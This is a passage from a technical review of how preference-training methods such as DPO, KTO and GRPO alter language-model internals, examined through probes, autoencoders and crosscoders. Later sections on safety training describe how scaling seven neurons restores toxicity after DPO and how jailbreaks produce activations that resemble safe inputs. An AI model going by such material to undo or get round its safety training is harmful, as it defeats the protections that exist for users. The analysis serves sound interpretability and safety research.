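Together with the angle between the two vectors, $\rho$ describes what happened to the feature. Some invented features with two-dimensional vectors show how:

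| Feature | $d_b$ | $d_a$ | $\rho$ | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared and unchanged | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0° |
| Shared but rotated | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.50 | 53° |
| Attenuated | (1, 0) | (0.7, 0) | 0.41 | 0° |
| Amplified | (1, 0) | (1.4, 0) | 0.58 | 0° |
| Only in the starting model | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | undefined |
| Only in the trained model | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | undefined |

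The boundaries between shared and exclusive features are a matter of convention. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) counts a feature as shared if $\rho$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and as exclusive to the trained model if $\rho$ is at least 0.9. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) is stricter and counts a feature as exclusive only if its decoder vector in the other model is exactly zero.

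### Six methods on three small models

Sinha and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Their starting points were the public instruction-tuned versions, so the study measures what further preference training changes in models that were already assistants. All runs lasted one epoch on some version of UltraFeedback and used LoRA of rank 16 on the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention layers. The other settings differed:

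| Method | Training data | Learning rate | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Multi-answer version, own answers | 0.000003 | Yes, KL coefficient 0.05 |
| GRPO | Multi-answer version, own answers | 0.000001 | No |
| DPO | Pairs | 0.0000005 | Yes |
| SimPO | Pairs | 0.0000005 | No |
| ORPO | Pairs | 0.000005 | No |
| KTO | Single answers, desirable or undesirable | 0.0000005 | Yes |

GRPO is listed without a reference model because its KL coefficient was zero, which also leaves these runs without a finite target.

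For each method and model, Sinha and colleagues trained a probe on every layer with 10,000 pairs and chose the layer where the probe had the highest held-out accuracy. They trained an autoencoder at that layer and a crosscoder on the average of that layer and its two neighbours. On Llama, the best layer was 11 for the starting model, PPO and SimPO; 13 for DPO and GRPO; 24 for KTO; and 25 for ORPO. Most comparisons between methods therefore also compare different depths in the network.

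### Preference information and written answers

The probes separate the six methods into three pairs. In the table below, their accuracy stands beside the models' scores on MT-Bench, for which GPT-5.4-mini graded 80 turns of conversation per model on a ten-point scale:

| | SmolLM3: probe (%) | MT-Bench | Llama: probe (%) | MT-Bench | Qwen: probe (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.6 | 4.84 | 84.4 | 6.33 | 89.0 | 7.35 |
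| PPO | 76.6 | 4.94 | 84.7 | 6.23 | 89.0 | 7.37 |
| SimPO | 76.6 | 4.59 | 84.6 | 6.62 | 89.1 | 7.33 |
| DPO | 76.7 | 4.70 | 80.3 | 6.45 | 84.7 | 7.39 |
| ORPO | 76.9 | 4.70 | 78.6 | 2.12 | 85.4 | 5.41 |
| GRPO | 81.8 | 4.69 | 94.6 | 6.36 | 94.8 | 7.35 |
| KTO | 92.2 | 4.70 | 95.8 | 6.31 | 97.0 | 7.28 |

PPO and SimPO left the accuracy within 0.3 points of the starting model's on all three models. DPO and ORPO lowered it by about four to six points on Llama and Qwen but not on SmolLM3. GRPO and KTO raised it on all three, KTO by as much as 15.6 points. With 10,000 pairs, an accuracy of 80 per cent has a standard error of 0.4 points, so the choice of pairs doesn't explain changes of this size. Each combination of model and method has only one reported result, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

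Before any of this training, a probe can already predict the judge's verdict from the starting models' activations on 77 to 89 per cent of pairs. Xu and colleagues found that their trained models gave UltraFeedback's preferred answer the higher log-probability on only 42 to 60 per cent of pairs. The models differ, and answer length lowers the log-probability measure, but activations can evidently contain far more information about the judge's preferences than answer probabilities do.

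Better decodability did not produce better answers. On Qwen, the five methods other than ORPO scored between 7.28 and 7.39 on MT-Bench, while the probe's accuracy ranged from 84.7 to 97.0 per cent. DPO had the highest MT-Bench score of the five and the lowest probe accuracy, and KTO had the reverse. I would not read anything into that order, because if single grades have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 80 has a standard error of about 0.22, twice the range of these scores. Still, MT-Bench showed no improvement from an eight-point gain in decodability, though one might have expected some. On each of the three models, the method with the top MT-Bench score had not raised decodability noticeably.

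Probe accuracy was also a poor indicator of model failure. ORPO's Llama model scored between 1.3 and 3.1 in every MT-Bench category, making it barely usable, yet its probe accuracy was only 1.7 points below the DPO model's. On Qwen, the damaged ORPO model had slightly higher probe accuracy than the healthy DPO model.

ORPO's collapse probably has more to do with the training run than with the method. Its learning rate was ten times that of DPO, SimPO and KTO, and unlike those methods it trains the model to imitate the preferred answers, which other models had written. In the comparisons reported in *SimPO* (2024), ORPO scored close to DPO and KTO on most measures. Sinha and colleagues suggest several internal causes for the collapse, such as drift in the activations or a loss of the mechanisms for following instructions, but the obvious first test, before looking for any of these, would be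 a run at a lower learning rate.

### Which activations did the probes read?

According to the appendix, the probes read activations at the final token of the prompt, but according to the main text, they read them at the final token of each answer. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the end of the prompt can't depend on the answer that follows. The two answers about the medicines would have identical activations there, and no probe could do better than chance. For pairs that share a prompt, the reported accuracies are possible only if the main text is correct.

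According to the appendix, the 10,000 pairs came from "the corresponding UltraFeedback data split". If that means each method's own version of the dataset, the probes for KTO and DPO used different answers, and some of KTO's advantage could come from easier pairs. This can't explain why GRPO differs from PPO, since both used the same version. Testing all the models on one fixed set of pairs would show whether the choice of pairs contributed to KTO's advantage.

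Presenting each pair in both orders also risks leaking test data into training. If cross-validation puts one copy in the training set and the reversed copy in the test set, the probe has in effect been trained on the test pair. Sinha and colleagues don't say whether they kept the copies together. With about 3,000 weights and 10,000 pairs, a probe can memorise a fair amount, so such a leak could inflate all the accuracies.

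### One feature per model

Sinha and colleagues used the autoencoders to track one "anchor" feature in each model family. They chose the feature with the highest average activation in the starting model, excluding special tokens and recurring template text. They then fed the trained models' activations into the starting model's autoencoder and compared how strongly the anchor activated.

ORPO weakened the anchor in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM3. Llama and Qwen were also the only two models whose MT-Bench scores collapsed, so the weakening is equally consistent with general damage to the model and a specific effect on preferences. KTO left the anchor's typical activation about the same but made it vary more from one text to the next. On SmolLM3, GRPO lowered the anchor's activation at layer 17 and raised it at layer 19.

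The anchor probably has little to do with preferences. It remained the feature with the highest average activation after every method and in every layer that Sinha and colleagues examined, including in the broken Llama model. A feature that active on all kinds of text is likely to represent something general. Sinha and colleagues say they selected anchors relevant to preference training, but the procedure they describe selects for average activation, and they don't say what the features respond to. Some of the readings also come from applying an autoencoder trained on layer 11 to activations from layer 24 or 25, where the same direction may represent something else.

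Several of the reported numbers can't be right as they stand:

- The anchors are features 15,132, 6,910 and 10,154, and another table mentions feature 15,879. A dictionary of 4,096 has no such entries. The real one must have had at least 15,880 if the numbering starts at zero.
- The autoencoders trained on 200,000 tokens in batches of 2,048, which makes 98 steps. The learning rate was supposed to rise for the first 100 steps, so training would have ended before it reached its full value.
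- ORPO is said to have lowered the anchor's median activation in Qwen by 400 per cent. An activation that can't be negative can fall by 100 per cent at most. Perhaps it fell to a fifth, which is a drop of 80 per cent, and someone calculated the 400 per cent increase needed to undo it.

Misprints could account for all three. Sixteen of the 18 autoencoders reconstruct activations well, capturing over 90 per cent of the variance. The other two, for KTO and ORPO on Llama, capture 71 and 80 per cent.

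A more serious problem affects the conclusion that KTO works through a few strongly active features. Sinha and colleagues base this on the summed size of the feature activations, which they put at about four times as high for KTO and ORPO as for the other methods on both Llama and Qwen. On Llama, the KTO and ORPO autoencoders come from layers 24 and 25 and all the others from layers 11 to 13. Activations in the residual stream usually grow with depth, because every layer adds to it. Qwen allows a comparison at the same layer, and there the difference almost disappears:

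| Qwen3-4B | Layer | Summed feature activation | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24 | 573 | 0.50 |
| KTO | 24 | 600 | 0.53 |
| DPO | 22 | 362 | 0.23 |
| ORPO | 22 | 397 | 0.26 |
| SimPO | 21 | 311 | 0.20 |
| GRPO | 20 | 301 | 0.16 |

At layer 24, KTO exceeds the starting model by 5 per cent. In the same table, four of the five trained models have a lower error than the starting model, which contradicts the claim that preference training consistently makes activations harder to reconstruct. The values in both columns vary mostly with the layer.

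### Shared, rotated and attenuated features

In the crosscoder comparison, most of the starting models' features remained after every method. KTO and ORPO shared the most features with the starting model. According to Sinha and colleagues, probe accuracy fell after DPO and ORPO because DPO rotated many of the shared features and ORPO attenuated many of them. KTO kept the old features and added useful new ones. PPO and SimPO changed little. Among the model families, SmolLM3 preserved its original features best, while Qwen gained more new features.

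Sinha and colleagues fitted the boundaries between these categories to the data separately for each run. In 17 of the 18 runs, a feature counts as exclusive to the trained model as soon as $\rho$ reaches 0.5, even though 0.5 is the value for a feature that is equally strong in both models, as *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) also notes. A feature whose decoder vectors have lengths of 1.00 and 1.01 would count as new, though it would be clearly shared under the more usual bands.

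The lower boundary in these runs is 0.4, so a shared feature has a $\rho$ between 0.4 and 0.5. Its vector is therefore shorter in the trained model than in the starting model, by up to a third, and a feature that training strengthened cannot count as shared. The exception is ORPO on Llama, where the shared range extends to 0.78 and includes features that became more than three times as strong. This wider range partly explains that run's high count of shared features.

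Another limitation is that between 94 and 97 per cent of the crosscoders' features were dead, meaning that they never became active. For Llama, the dictionary had 24,576 features, eight times the 3,072 dimensions of the residual stream, but only some 800 to 1,200 were in use. About 200 to 220 were active for each model on an average input. That is between a sixth and a little over a quarter of those in use, which is not very sparse. Sinha and colleagues required each crosscoder to capture at least 75 per cent of the variance in both models, but on Llama only those for DPO and GRPO did. Those for PPO and SimPO narrowly missed the threshold, while those for KTO and ORPO captured about 70 per cent for the starting model.

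On Llama, the DPO and GRPO crosscoders both used layers 12 to 14, so comparing them is fairer. They fit almost equally well, each capturing 78 per cent of the variance in the starting model and 77 per cent in the trained one, with the same number of active features. Yet the probes for these two models differ by 14 points. One possible reason is that, according to the main text, the crosscoders read the final token of the prompt, before the model has seen an answer. Whatever makes the answers easier or harder to tell apart may not have happened by then.

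Rotation also can't explain a lower probe accuracy by itself. Suppose that training turned every activation $x$ into $Rx$, where $R$ is a rotation. A probe with the weights $Rv$ then gives exactly the old scores, because

$$(Rv)\cdot(Rx)=v\cdot x$$

Sinha and colleagues train a new probe for each model, so the probe would learn the rotated direction $Rv$ without losing accuracy. Uniform attenuation wouldn't lower accuracy either, since larger probe weights compensate for it. Accuracy falls only if features come to overlap or if the relevant ones shrink relative to everything else in the activations. Either may have happened after DPO, but counting rotated features doesn't show whether either did.

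*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) found much more change after SimPO in another model. It used crosscoders to compare Gemma-2-9b-it with a SimPO-trained version. Among the features that distinguished the two, those related to following instructions increased by 152 per cent and those related to managing hallucinations fell by 69 per cent. So it seems unlikely that SimPO generally leaves a model's internals unchanged.

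How hard a run trains the model may matter more. SimPO drifted much further from the starting model than DPO did in the runs of Xu and colleagues, whose main experiment used a peak learning rate of 0.00002. Sinha and colleagues trained SimPO at a fortieth of that rate and trained fewer matrices. With about 61,000 pairs in batches of 32, one epoch has roughly 1,900 steps. Adam moves a parameter by at most about the learning rate per step, so no LoRA parameter could move by much more than 0.001 during the run. Perhaps SimPO preserved the geometry here because the parameters moved too little to change it. But DPO had the same learning rate and nearly the same number of steps, so the light training can't explain why decodability fell after DPO.

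### The internal groups and the two-property classification

If loss shape or the use of a reference model determined what happens inside, methods that share the property should end up in the same group. They don't:

| Effect on decodability | Method | Loss shape | Finite target | Reference model in these runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | PPO | Policy gradient, roughly linear | Yes | Yes |
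| Almost none | SimPO | Logistic, saturating | No | No |
| Lower on two of three models | DPO | Logistic, saturating | No | Yes |
| Lower on two of three models | ORPO | Logistic, plus a supervised term | No | No |
| Higher on all three | KTO | Bell-shaped weight on each answer | No | Yes |
| Higher on all three | GRPO | Policy gradient, group-normalised | No | No |

Neither the use of a reference model nor the shape of the loss predicts which group a method belongs to. Each group contains one method with a reference model and one without. DPO and SimPO share a saturating logistic loss but belong to different groups, while SimPO shares a group with PPO, whose KL penalty gives it a finite target. The preference models in Raheja and Pochhi's taxonomy don't predict the groups either, since PPO, DPO, SimPO and GRPO are all assigned Bradley-Terry but are spread over all three groups. Gaikwad's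 algebraic scheme puts SimPO together with ORPO, but they are in different groups here.

The prediction failed, but six methods make for a weak test. Three use a reference model and three don't, so pairing them at random would put one of each in every pair 40 per cent of the time. The result rules out a strong link between reference use and decodability, but not a moderate one. The evidence on loss shape is even weaker. PPO is the only method here with a finite target, and it also differs from the offline methods in its data, learning rate and training algorithm. Sinha and colleagues did not test IPO, which would have allowed a comparison with DPO on the same preference pairs and with the same reference model.

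DPO and SimPO offer the closest to a controlled comparison, because both used the same pairs, learning rate, batch size and LoRA settings. DPO lowered probe accuracy by about four points on Llama and Qwen, and SimPO did not change it. But besides having no reference model, SimPO also differs from DPO in its length correction, its offset and its higher limit on text length. ORPO also works without a reference model and lowered accuracy as much as DPO did, so removing the reference model is not enough to preserve accuracy.

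Whether a method compares two answers directly or scores them one at a time fits these results better. None of the methods that compare answers directly (DPO, SimPO and ORPO) raised decodability, whereas two of the three that score them one at a time did (GRPO and KTO, but not PPO). Gorbatovski and colleagues found that this same distinction predicted behaviour better than the choice of score or loss curve. However, the two groups also differed in their training data. PPO, GRPO and KTO all used different versions of UltraFeedback from the pairwise methods, and PPO and GRPO trained on answers they had generated themselves. These results therefore can't show whether the loss or the data made the difference. Running DPO on the answers that GRPO generates, ranked by the same reward, would separate the two.

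Sinha and colleagues argue that methods damage the model's representation of preferences when they treat log-probability differences as a classification signal, but not when they use them for iterative policy improvement. They name SimPO and GRPO as examples of the iterative kind. But SimPO isn't iterative, because it trains on a fixed set of pairs and never generates an answer, and Raheja and Pochhi list it as offline. Its loss is a classification loss on log-probability differences, like DPO's. Without SimPO, the explanation covers PPO and GRPO, but KTO becomes a counterexample, because it also trains on a fixed dataset and had the highest decodability of all.

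Their account of KTO has a similar problem. They attribute its success to loss aversion, a heavier weight on undesirable answers that strengthens the push against them. But in their runs, desirable and undesirable answers both had a weight of 1.0, so that asymmetry doesn't explain why preferences were easier to read after KTO.

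## What can internal evidence add to behavioural tests?

In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, Qwen scored almost the same on MT-Bench after DPO as after KTO, but a probe predicted the judge's preferences about twelve points more accurately from the KTO model. This gap doesn't matter if we judge training methods only by the text their models produce. But two models with equal scores may compute their answers differently, and an internal standard takes this into account because the models may then fail differently when the inputs change or someone trains them further.

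### The case for each standard

The behavioural standard is attractive because users see only a model's outputs. Internal measures also get their meaning from behaviour, since an "instruction-following" feature would be of no interest if it had nothing to do with following instructions. And behaviour is often enough to spot a failure. Sinha and colleagues concede that MT-Bench alone revealed the collapse of their ORPO models, but they want internal measurements to find out why it happened.

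Nobody tests a model on every input. This weakens the best argument for judging by outputs, which is that a difference that changes no output on any input can't harm anyone. If a model refuses all of 1,000 harmful requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). That bound holds only for requests of the same kind, so it doesn't cover jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safety training.

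Further training poses a deeper problem for behavioural tests because it acts on a model's weights, and models with identical outputs can have different weights. Suppose two tiny models both compute $f(x)=abx$, one with $a=b=1$ and the other with $a=10$ and $b=0.1$, so that their outputs match for every input. A small gradient step changes the product $ab$ in proportion to $a^2+b^2$, which is 2 for the first model and about 100 for the second. The same fine-tuning step therefore changes the second model's output about fifty times as much, and no test of outputs beforehand could have revealed this difference.

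Two models that behave equally well can be fine-tuned and tested again, so behavioural tests may still reveal differences that the first round missed. Internal evidence adds to these tests if researchers can use it to predict which of the two models will fail, or to choose which of the many possible tests to run. Observing that the models differ internally isn't enough for either purpose, so the most useful studies are those that intervene on the models' internals.

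### How seven neurons brought toxicity back

An early study of this kind was Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium less toxic and then looked for what had changed. Their analysis concerns the MLP blocks, which hold 4,096 neurons in each layer of this model. Leaving out bias terms, a block adds

$$\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=\mathrm{GeLU}(k_i\cdot x)$$

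to the residual stream. The key vector $k_i$ determines when neuron $i$ is active and the value vector $v_i$ determines what it writes. GeLU passes large positive numbers through almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative values.

Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments, then searched for value vectors pointing in the probe's direction. Several of these promoted insults and obscenities. The DPO training used Wikipedia sentences as prompts, with an ordinary continuation preferred and a toxic one rejected. After training on about 6,000 pairs, the model's average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

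Training left the toxic value vectors in place, and every parameter vector kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original value. However, the residual stream reaching the toxic neurons had changed and now activated them less. Lee and colleagues traced this shift to tiny changes in many earlier neurons, most of whose value vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the shift. These neurons could still contribute to it because GeLU activations can be slightly negative. If training moves a value vector by −0.01 along some direction and the neuron's activation is −0.1, the neuron adds 0.001 in the positive direction, and ten thousand such neurons add 10.

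To undo the training, Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO, and the model still predicted ordinary text as well as it had after DPO. The scaling mainly makes each neuron's output about ten times as large when the neuron is active. Lee and colleagues say that it also enlarges the region in which the neurons are active, but under their formula the region stays the same, because $10k\cdot x$ is positive exactly when $k\cdot x$ is. (With the bias terms included, the region can change somewhat.) Larger outputs from these neurons would probably make the model more toxic even before DPO, so the obvious control is to apply the same scaling to that model.

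The experiment shows that the trained model could still produce toxic text and that a small edit was enough to make it do so, but not that DPO had worked by reducing the activity of those seven neurons.

### What later work revised

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested whether DPO works mainly by quieting toxic neurons. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one model or input into another and measures the effect on the output. They ran the pre-DPO model with chosen neurons set to their average activation after DPO. If the explanation is right, patching the toxic neurons alone should reproduce most of the reduction in toxicity.

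| Toxicity score | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| The 256 most toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| All neurons that lowered the toxic signal patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

The 256 neurons most aligned with the toxicity probe account for between 2.5 and 24 per cent of DPO's effect. The rest comes from small shifts across the whole network. After DPO, a little over half of all MLP neurons wrote less in the toxic direction and the others wrote more, but the total written in that direction fell.

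Yang and colleagues attribute DPO's effect to four groups of neurons, defined by whether a neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before training. These two criteria cover every neuron, so the four groups together are all the neurons whose change lowered the toxic signal. Patching them roughly matches DPO, and on two models beats it, which isn't very surprising because the patch keeps the helpful changes and leaves out the unhelpful ones. The result against the 256 neurons is more informative.

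They also reduced toxicity without using anything from the DPO-trained model, by changing the activations of 55 per cent of the neurons by 1 per cent each, away from toxicity. On Llama, this gave a toxicity score of 0.241, the same as DPO, through a different mechanism. But the edited model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped less with the originals (an F1 score of 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO), so another behavioural measure was enough to distinguish the two models.

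Both papers suggest that DPO changes the weights so little because of its KL regularisation. Neither experiment tests this, and DPO's loss contains no separate KL penalty. A short run at a low learning rate would also change the weights very little. Training for the same number of steps with the same logistic loss but no reference model would separate the two explanations.

### Safety training on a small scale

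*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of training a model to refuse: supervised fine-tuning on refusals, DPO, and unlearning, which adds a loss term that lowers the probability of the unsafe answer. Most of its experiments used a small transformer and an artificial language in which each input combines a task with the thing it applies to. Whether an input is unsafe depends on the combination, just as "design a bomb" is unsafe but "design a bicycle" is not. The model was trained to output a special empty token for unsafe inputs.

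All three methods produced the same kind of change. Safety training changed a layer's weight matrix $W$ by an amount $\Delta W$ that responded mainly to unsafe inputs, and the output of $\Delta W$ lay largely in directions that $W$ couldn't produce. As a result, the activations for safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters. Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models showed similar clusters on 500 safe and unsafe instructions.

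To check that $\Delta W$ caused the refusals, Jain and colleagues replaced the layer's weights by

$$W_\alpha=W+\alpha\,\Delta W$$

and varied $\alpha$. Raising it from 0 to 1 strengthened the separation and left behaviour on safe inputs much the same. Going beyond 1 made the supervised model more resistant to jailbreaks than its training had. Successful jailbreaks, in turn, produced activations that looked like those of safe inputs, so $\Delta W$ hardly responded to them. Against one of the DPO models, the success rate ranged from 31.5 to 97.2 per cent depending on the type of attack.

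DPO and unlearning separated the clusters more than supervised fine-tuning did, and their models were harder to jailbreak. These two methods differ in both properties of the classification. DPO has a reference model and a push that fades, whereas the unlearning loss has no reference model and its push on the unsafe answer's log-probability never fades. But both methods explicitly lower the probability of a rejected answer, so the internal evidence here supports this targeted repulsion as the explanation, rather than loss shape or reference model.

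It is less clear that ranking the methods required internal evidence, since Jain and colleagues also describe supervised fine-tuning as the weaker method in its behaviour. To test whether cluster separation adds anything, one could compare models that refuse equally often on ordinary unsafe inputs.

### More recent interventions

Yang and colleagues found that the effects of DPO are spread across the whole network, but *Alignment is Localized* (2025) argues the opposite. Its experiment feeds the same text to a base model and a preference-tuned one, replaces one layer's hidden states in one model with those from the other, and measures how much the margin between the preferred and rejected answers changes.

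The two results may conflict less than they seem to. A layer's hidden state contains everything the earlier layers have written, so copying layer 15's state from the tuned model into the base model includes the effects of tuning in layers 1 to 15. A large change in the margin at that layer shows where the accumulated difference takes effect, which is compatible with thousands of small contributions from earlier layers. The two studies also measure different things, one the toxicity of generated text and the other the probabilities of recorded answers.

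*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) compares training objectives. It examines whether a model that learns to resist pressure from a user also becomes less likely to change its answer when the user offers good evidence. This trade-off appeared with DPO, with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone, and with steering, which alters activations while the model runs and needs no training.

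Behavioural tests discovered the trade-off, but internal measurements suggest why changing the method didn't help. Of the 50 MLP neurons most involved in each of the two behaviours, between 38 and 90 per cent were the same, depending on the model and dataset, compared with less than 0.03 per cent expected by chance. The steering directions for the two behaviours also pointed partly the same way, with cosines from 0.40 to 0.84 across all 16 combinations of model and dataset. If the same neurons serve both behaviours, a method that suppresses one behaviour will tend to affect the other, whatever loss it uses. This overlap is only a correlation, so a direct test of the explanation would be to suppress only the neurons that the behaviours don't share and check whether the trade-off shrinks.

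None of this evidence establishes whether saturating and non-saturating losses change a model's internals differently. To test that, someone would have to train models from the same starting point with DPO, IPO and SimPO, then apply the same intervention to each.

### What probes can miss

A probe can succeed even when the model ignores the information it detects. Suppose an activation contains two numbers that both encode whether an answer is good, but the later layers use only one. A probe on the other number would be right every time, yet setting that number to zero would not change the output.

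A failed probe is just as ambiguous. Suppose now that each number is either 1 or −1 and that an answer is good when its two numbers match. The good answers are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the bad ones are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Subtracting a bad answer from a good one gives (0, 2), (2, 0), (−2, 0) or (0, −2). A linear probe that scores (0, 2) correctly must get (0, −2) wrong, and the same holds for the other two, so it can get at most half of these differences right. A classifier that multiplies each answer's two numbers before comparing the answers is always right. The lower probe accuracy after DPO in Sinha and colleagues' study could therefore mean that the information was lost, or that the model now stores it in a form a linear probe can't read.

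Sinha and colleagues also point out that post-training can weaken detection by probes even while behaviour appears to improve. They describe their results as diagnostic and make no causal claim about particular components.

### Features that only seem new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* shows that many crosscoder features that seem to have been created by training are artefacts of the crosscoder's loss. These features seem new because their decoder vectors have zero length in the starting model. The original crosscoder keeps its features sparse by penalising each one by its activation multiplied by the combined length of its two decoder vectors, and this penalty can produce the artefacts in two ways.

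One problem is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 1 to the trained model's activations and one of length 0.15 to the starting model's. With the feature's activation fixed at 1 and a penalty of 0.4 per unit of length, the loss is lowest when each decoder vector is shortened by 0.2, or to zero if it is shorter than that. The trained model's vector shrinks to 0.8 and the starting model's to zero, so the feature looks exclusive to the trained model even though the starting model also has the concept.

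The other is latent decoupling. If a concept is equally strong in both models, the crosscoder can represent it with one shared feature, with a penalty of $1+1=2$, or with a separate feature for each model, with a penalty of $(1+0)+(0+1)=2$. Because the penalties are equal, nothing prevents the crosscoder from splitting a shared concept into two features that each appear exclusive to one model.

A check called Latent Scaling exposes both problems. It takes the feature's decoder vector $d_a$ from the trained model and asks how large a multiple of it best explains each model's activations:

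$$q_m=\arg\min_q\sum\lVert x_m-q\,f\,d_a\rVert^2,\qquad \nu=\frac{q_b}{q_a}$$

The sum runs over many tokens, $f$ is the feature's activation, $x_m$ is the activation vector of model $m$, $b$ is the starting model, and $a$ is the trained model. A ratio $\nu$ near 0 means that the feature really is specific to the trained model, and one near 1 means that both models have it. In the shrinkage example, $\nu$ is 0.15 rather than 0. Applying the check separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error shows which of the two artefacts is present.

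The paper replaces the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch and doesn't penalise length. A shared feature then counts once towards the limit on activations, while two exclusive features count as two. In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training, most of the old crosscoder's 3,176 apparently chat-specific features failed the check, while most of those from BatchTopK passed.

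An intervention experiment supported the remedy. The experimenters ranked BatchTopK's features by how specific to the chat model they appeared from their decoder lengths. They then added either the top or bottom half to the base model's activations in a middle layer, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. Near the start of an answer, the top half reduced the divergence by 50 per cent and the bottom half by 6 per cent. With the old crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the features that had the most effect.

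Even the better crosscoder misses a lot. Over whole answers, the part of the chat model's activations that it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed. The crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now responds to different inputs.

Sinha and colleagues' crosscoders use a fixed budget of active features, which should make them less likely to misclassify shared features as exclusive to one model, but they also add a penalty on sparsity and decoder geometry. Latent Scaling would show how many of the features the researchers count as exclusive really are.

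### Steering as a causal test

*DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse features to steer a model, which goes further than naming them. It uses one sparse autoencoder to recognise the kind of prompt and another, in a late layer, to alter the answer. For each kind of prompt, it uses UltraFeedback's pairs to calculate which answer features are active more often in rejected than in preferred answers. It then turns those features down wherever they are active as the model generates an answer, without changing the model's weights.

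| | MT-Bench: start | DPO | Steering | AlpacaEval: start | DPO | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.91 | 4.36 | 4.39 | 17.5 | 15.8 | 19.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.39 | 5.05 | 5.02 | 21.1 | 17.4 | 20.0 |

Steering and DPO scored almost the same on MT-Bench for both Gemma models, although steering edits activations and DPO retrains the network. On AlpacaEval, their scores differed by about three points for each model. On Qwen3-8B, DPO was clearly better on both tests. Wedgwood and colleagues tuned DPO only lightly and advise caution about small differences.

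The gains on MT-Bench are causal evidence that the chosen features affect what the judge rewards. Steering a fixed set of features regardless of the prompt lowered the smaller model's score to 3.49, so the choice of features matters. Most of the features concern style and organisation, which an automated judge may reward even when the answers are no better. Longer answers don't explain the result, since the steered Gemma models wrote slightly less than before on AlpacaEval.

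Steering doesn't show that DPO works through the same features. One could test this by returning those features in the DPO-trained model to their level before DPO training. If DPO's gain disappears, the gain depended on those features. The same experiment on models trained with IPO and SimPO would show whether different objectives rely on the same features to get similar scores.

Editing a network's internals can push it into a state it would never reach by itself, and the damage then shows little about normal operation. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing reward models, warns that patching can do this, particularly when activations are replaced with zeros. Comparing each edit with a random one of the same size helps to separate a specific effect from general disruption.

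### A protocol for comparing two objectives

Comparing DPO with IPO tests loss shape, and comparing DPO with the same loss on the policy's own margin tests the reference model. Either comparison could run as follows:

1. Start from the same model and use the same pairs. Give both objectives the same number of trials to find a learning rate and a value of $\beta$ or $\tau$, then train several seeds of each.
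2. Match the models' behaviour. Pick checkpoints that agree, within a tolerance fixed beforehand, on the main benchmarks, refusal rate and answer length. Measuring a win rate to within two points either way takes about 2,400 prompts.
3. Record the log-probabilities of preferred, rejected and unrelated answers, and the KL divergence from the starting model on the policy's own answers.
4. Measure activations in the same layers on the same texts. Write down which model of each pair should fail more often under new conditions, once from the internal measures and once from behaviour and probabilities alone.
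5. Exchange the same component between the two models, in both directions, and compare the effect with that of a random component of the same size.
6. Change the conditions. Try jailbreaks, other languages and long conversations, fine-tune both models briefly on the same new data, and repeat the behavioural tests.

The internal standard gains support if its predictions in step 4 are right more often than those based on behaviour and probabilities, and if exchanging the component in question also transfers the failure. The behavioural standard gains support if behaviour and probabilities predict just as well, or if models that differ internally still behave alike under every new condition. If two DPO runs with different seeds differ internally as much as a DPO run and an IPO run do, the internal difference cannot be attributed to the objective.

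One pair of models isn't enough to settle the question, because random guessing would correctly identify the failing model half the time. With ten independent pairs, guessing would get nine or more right only about 1% of the time.
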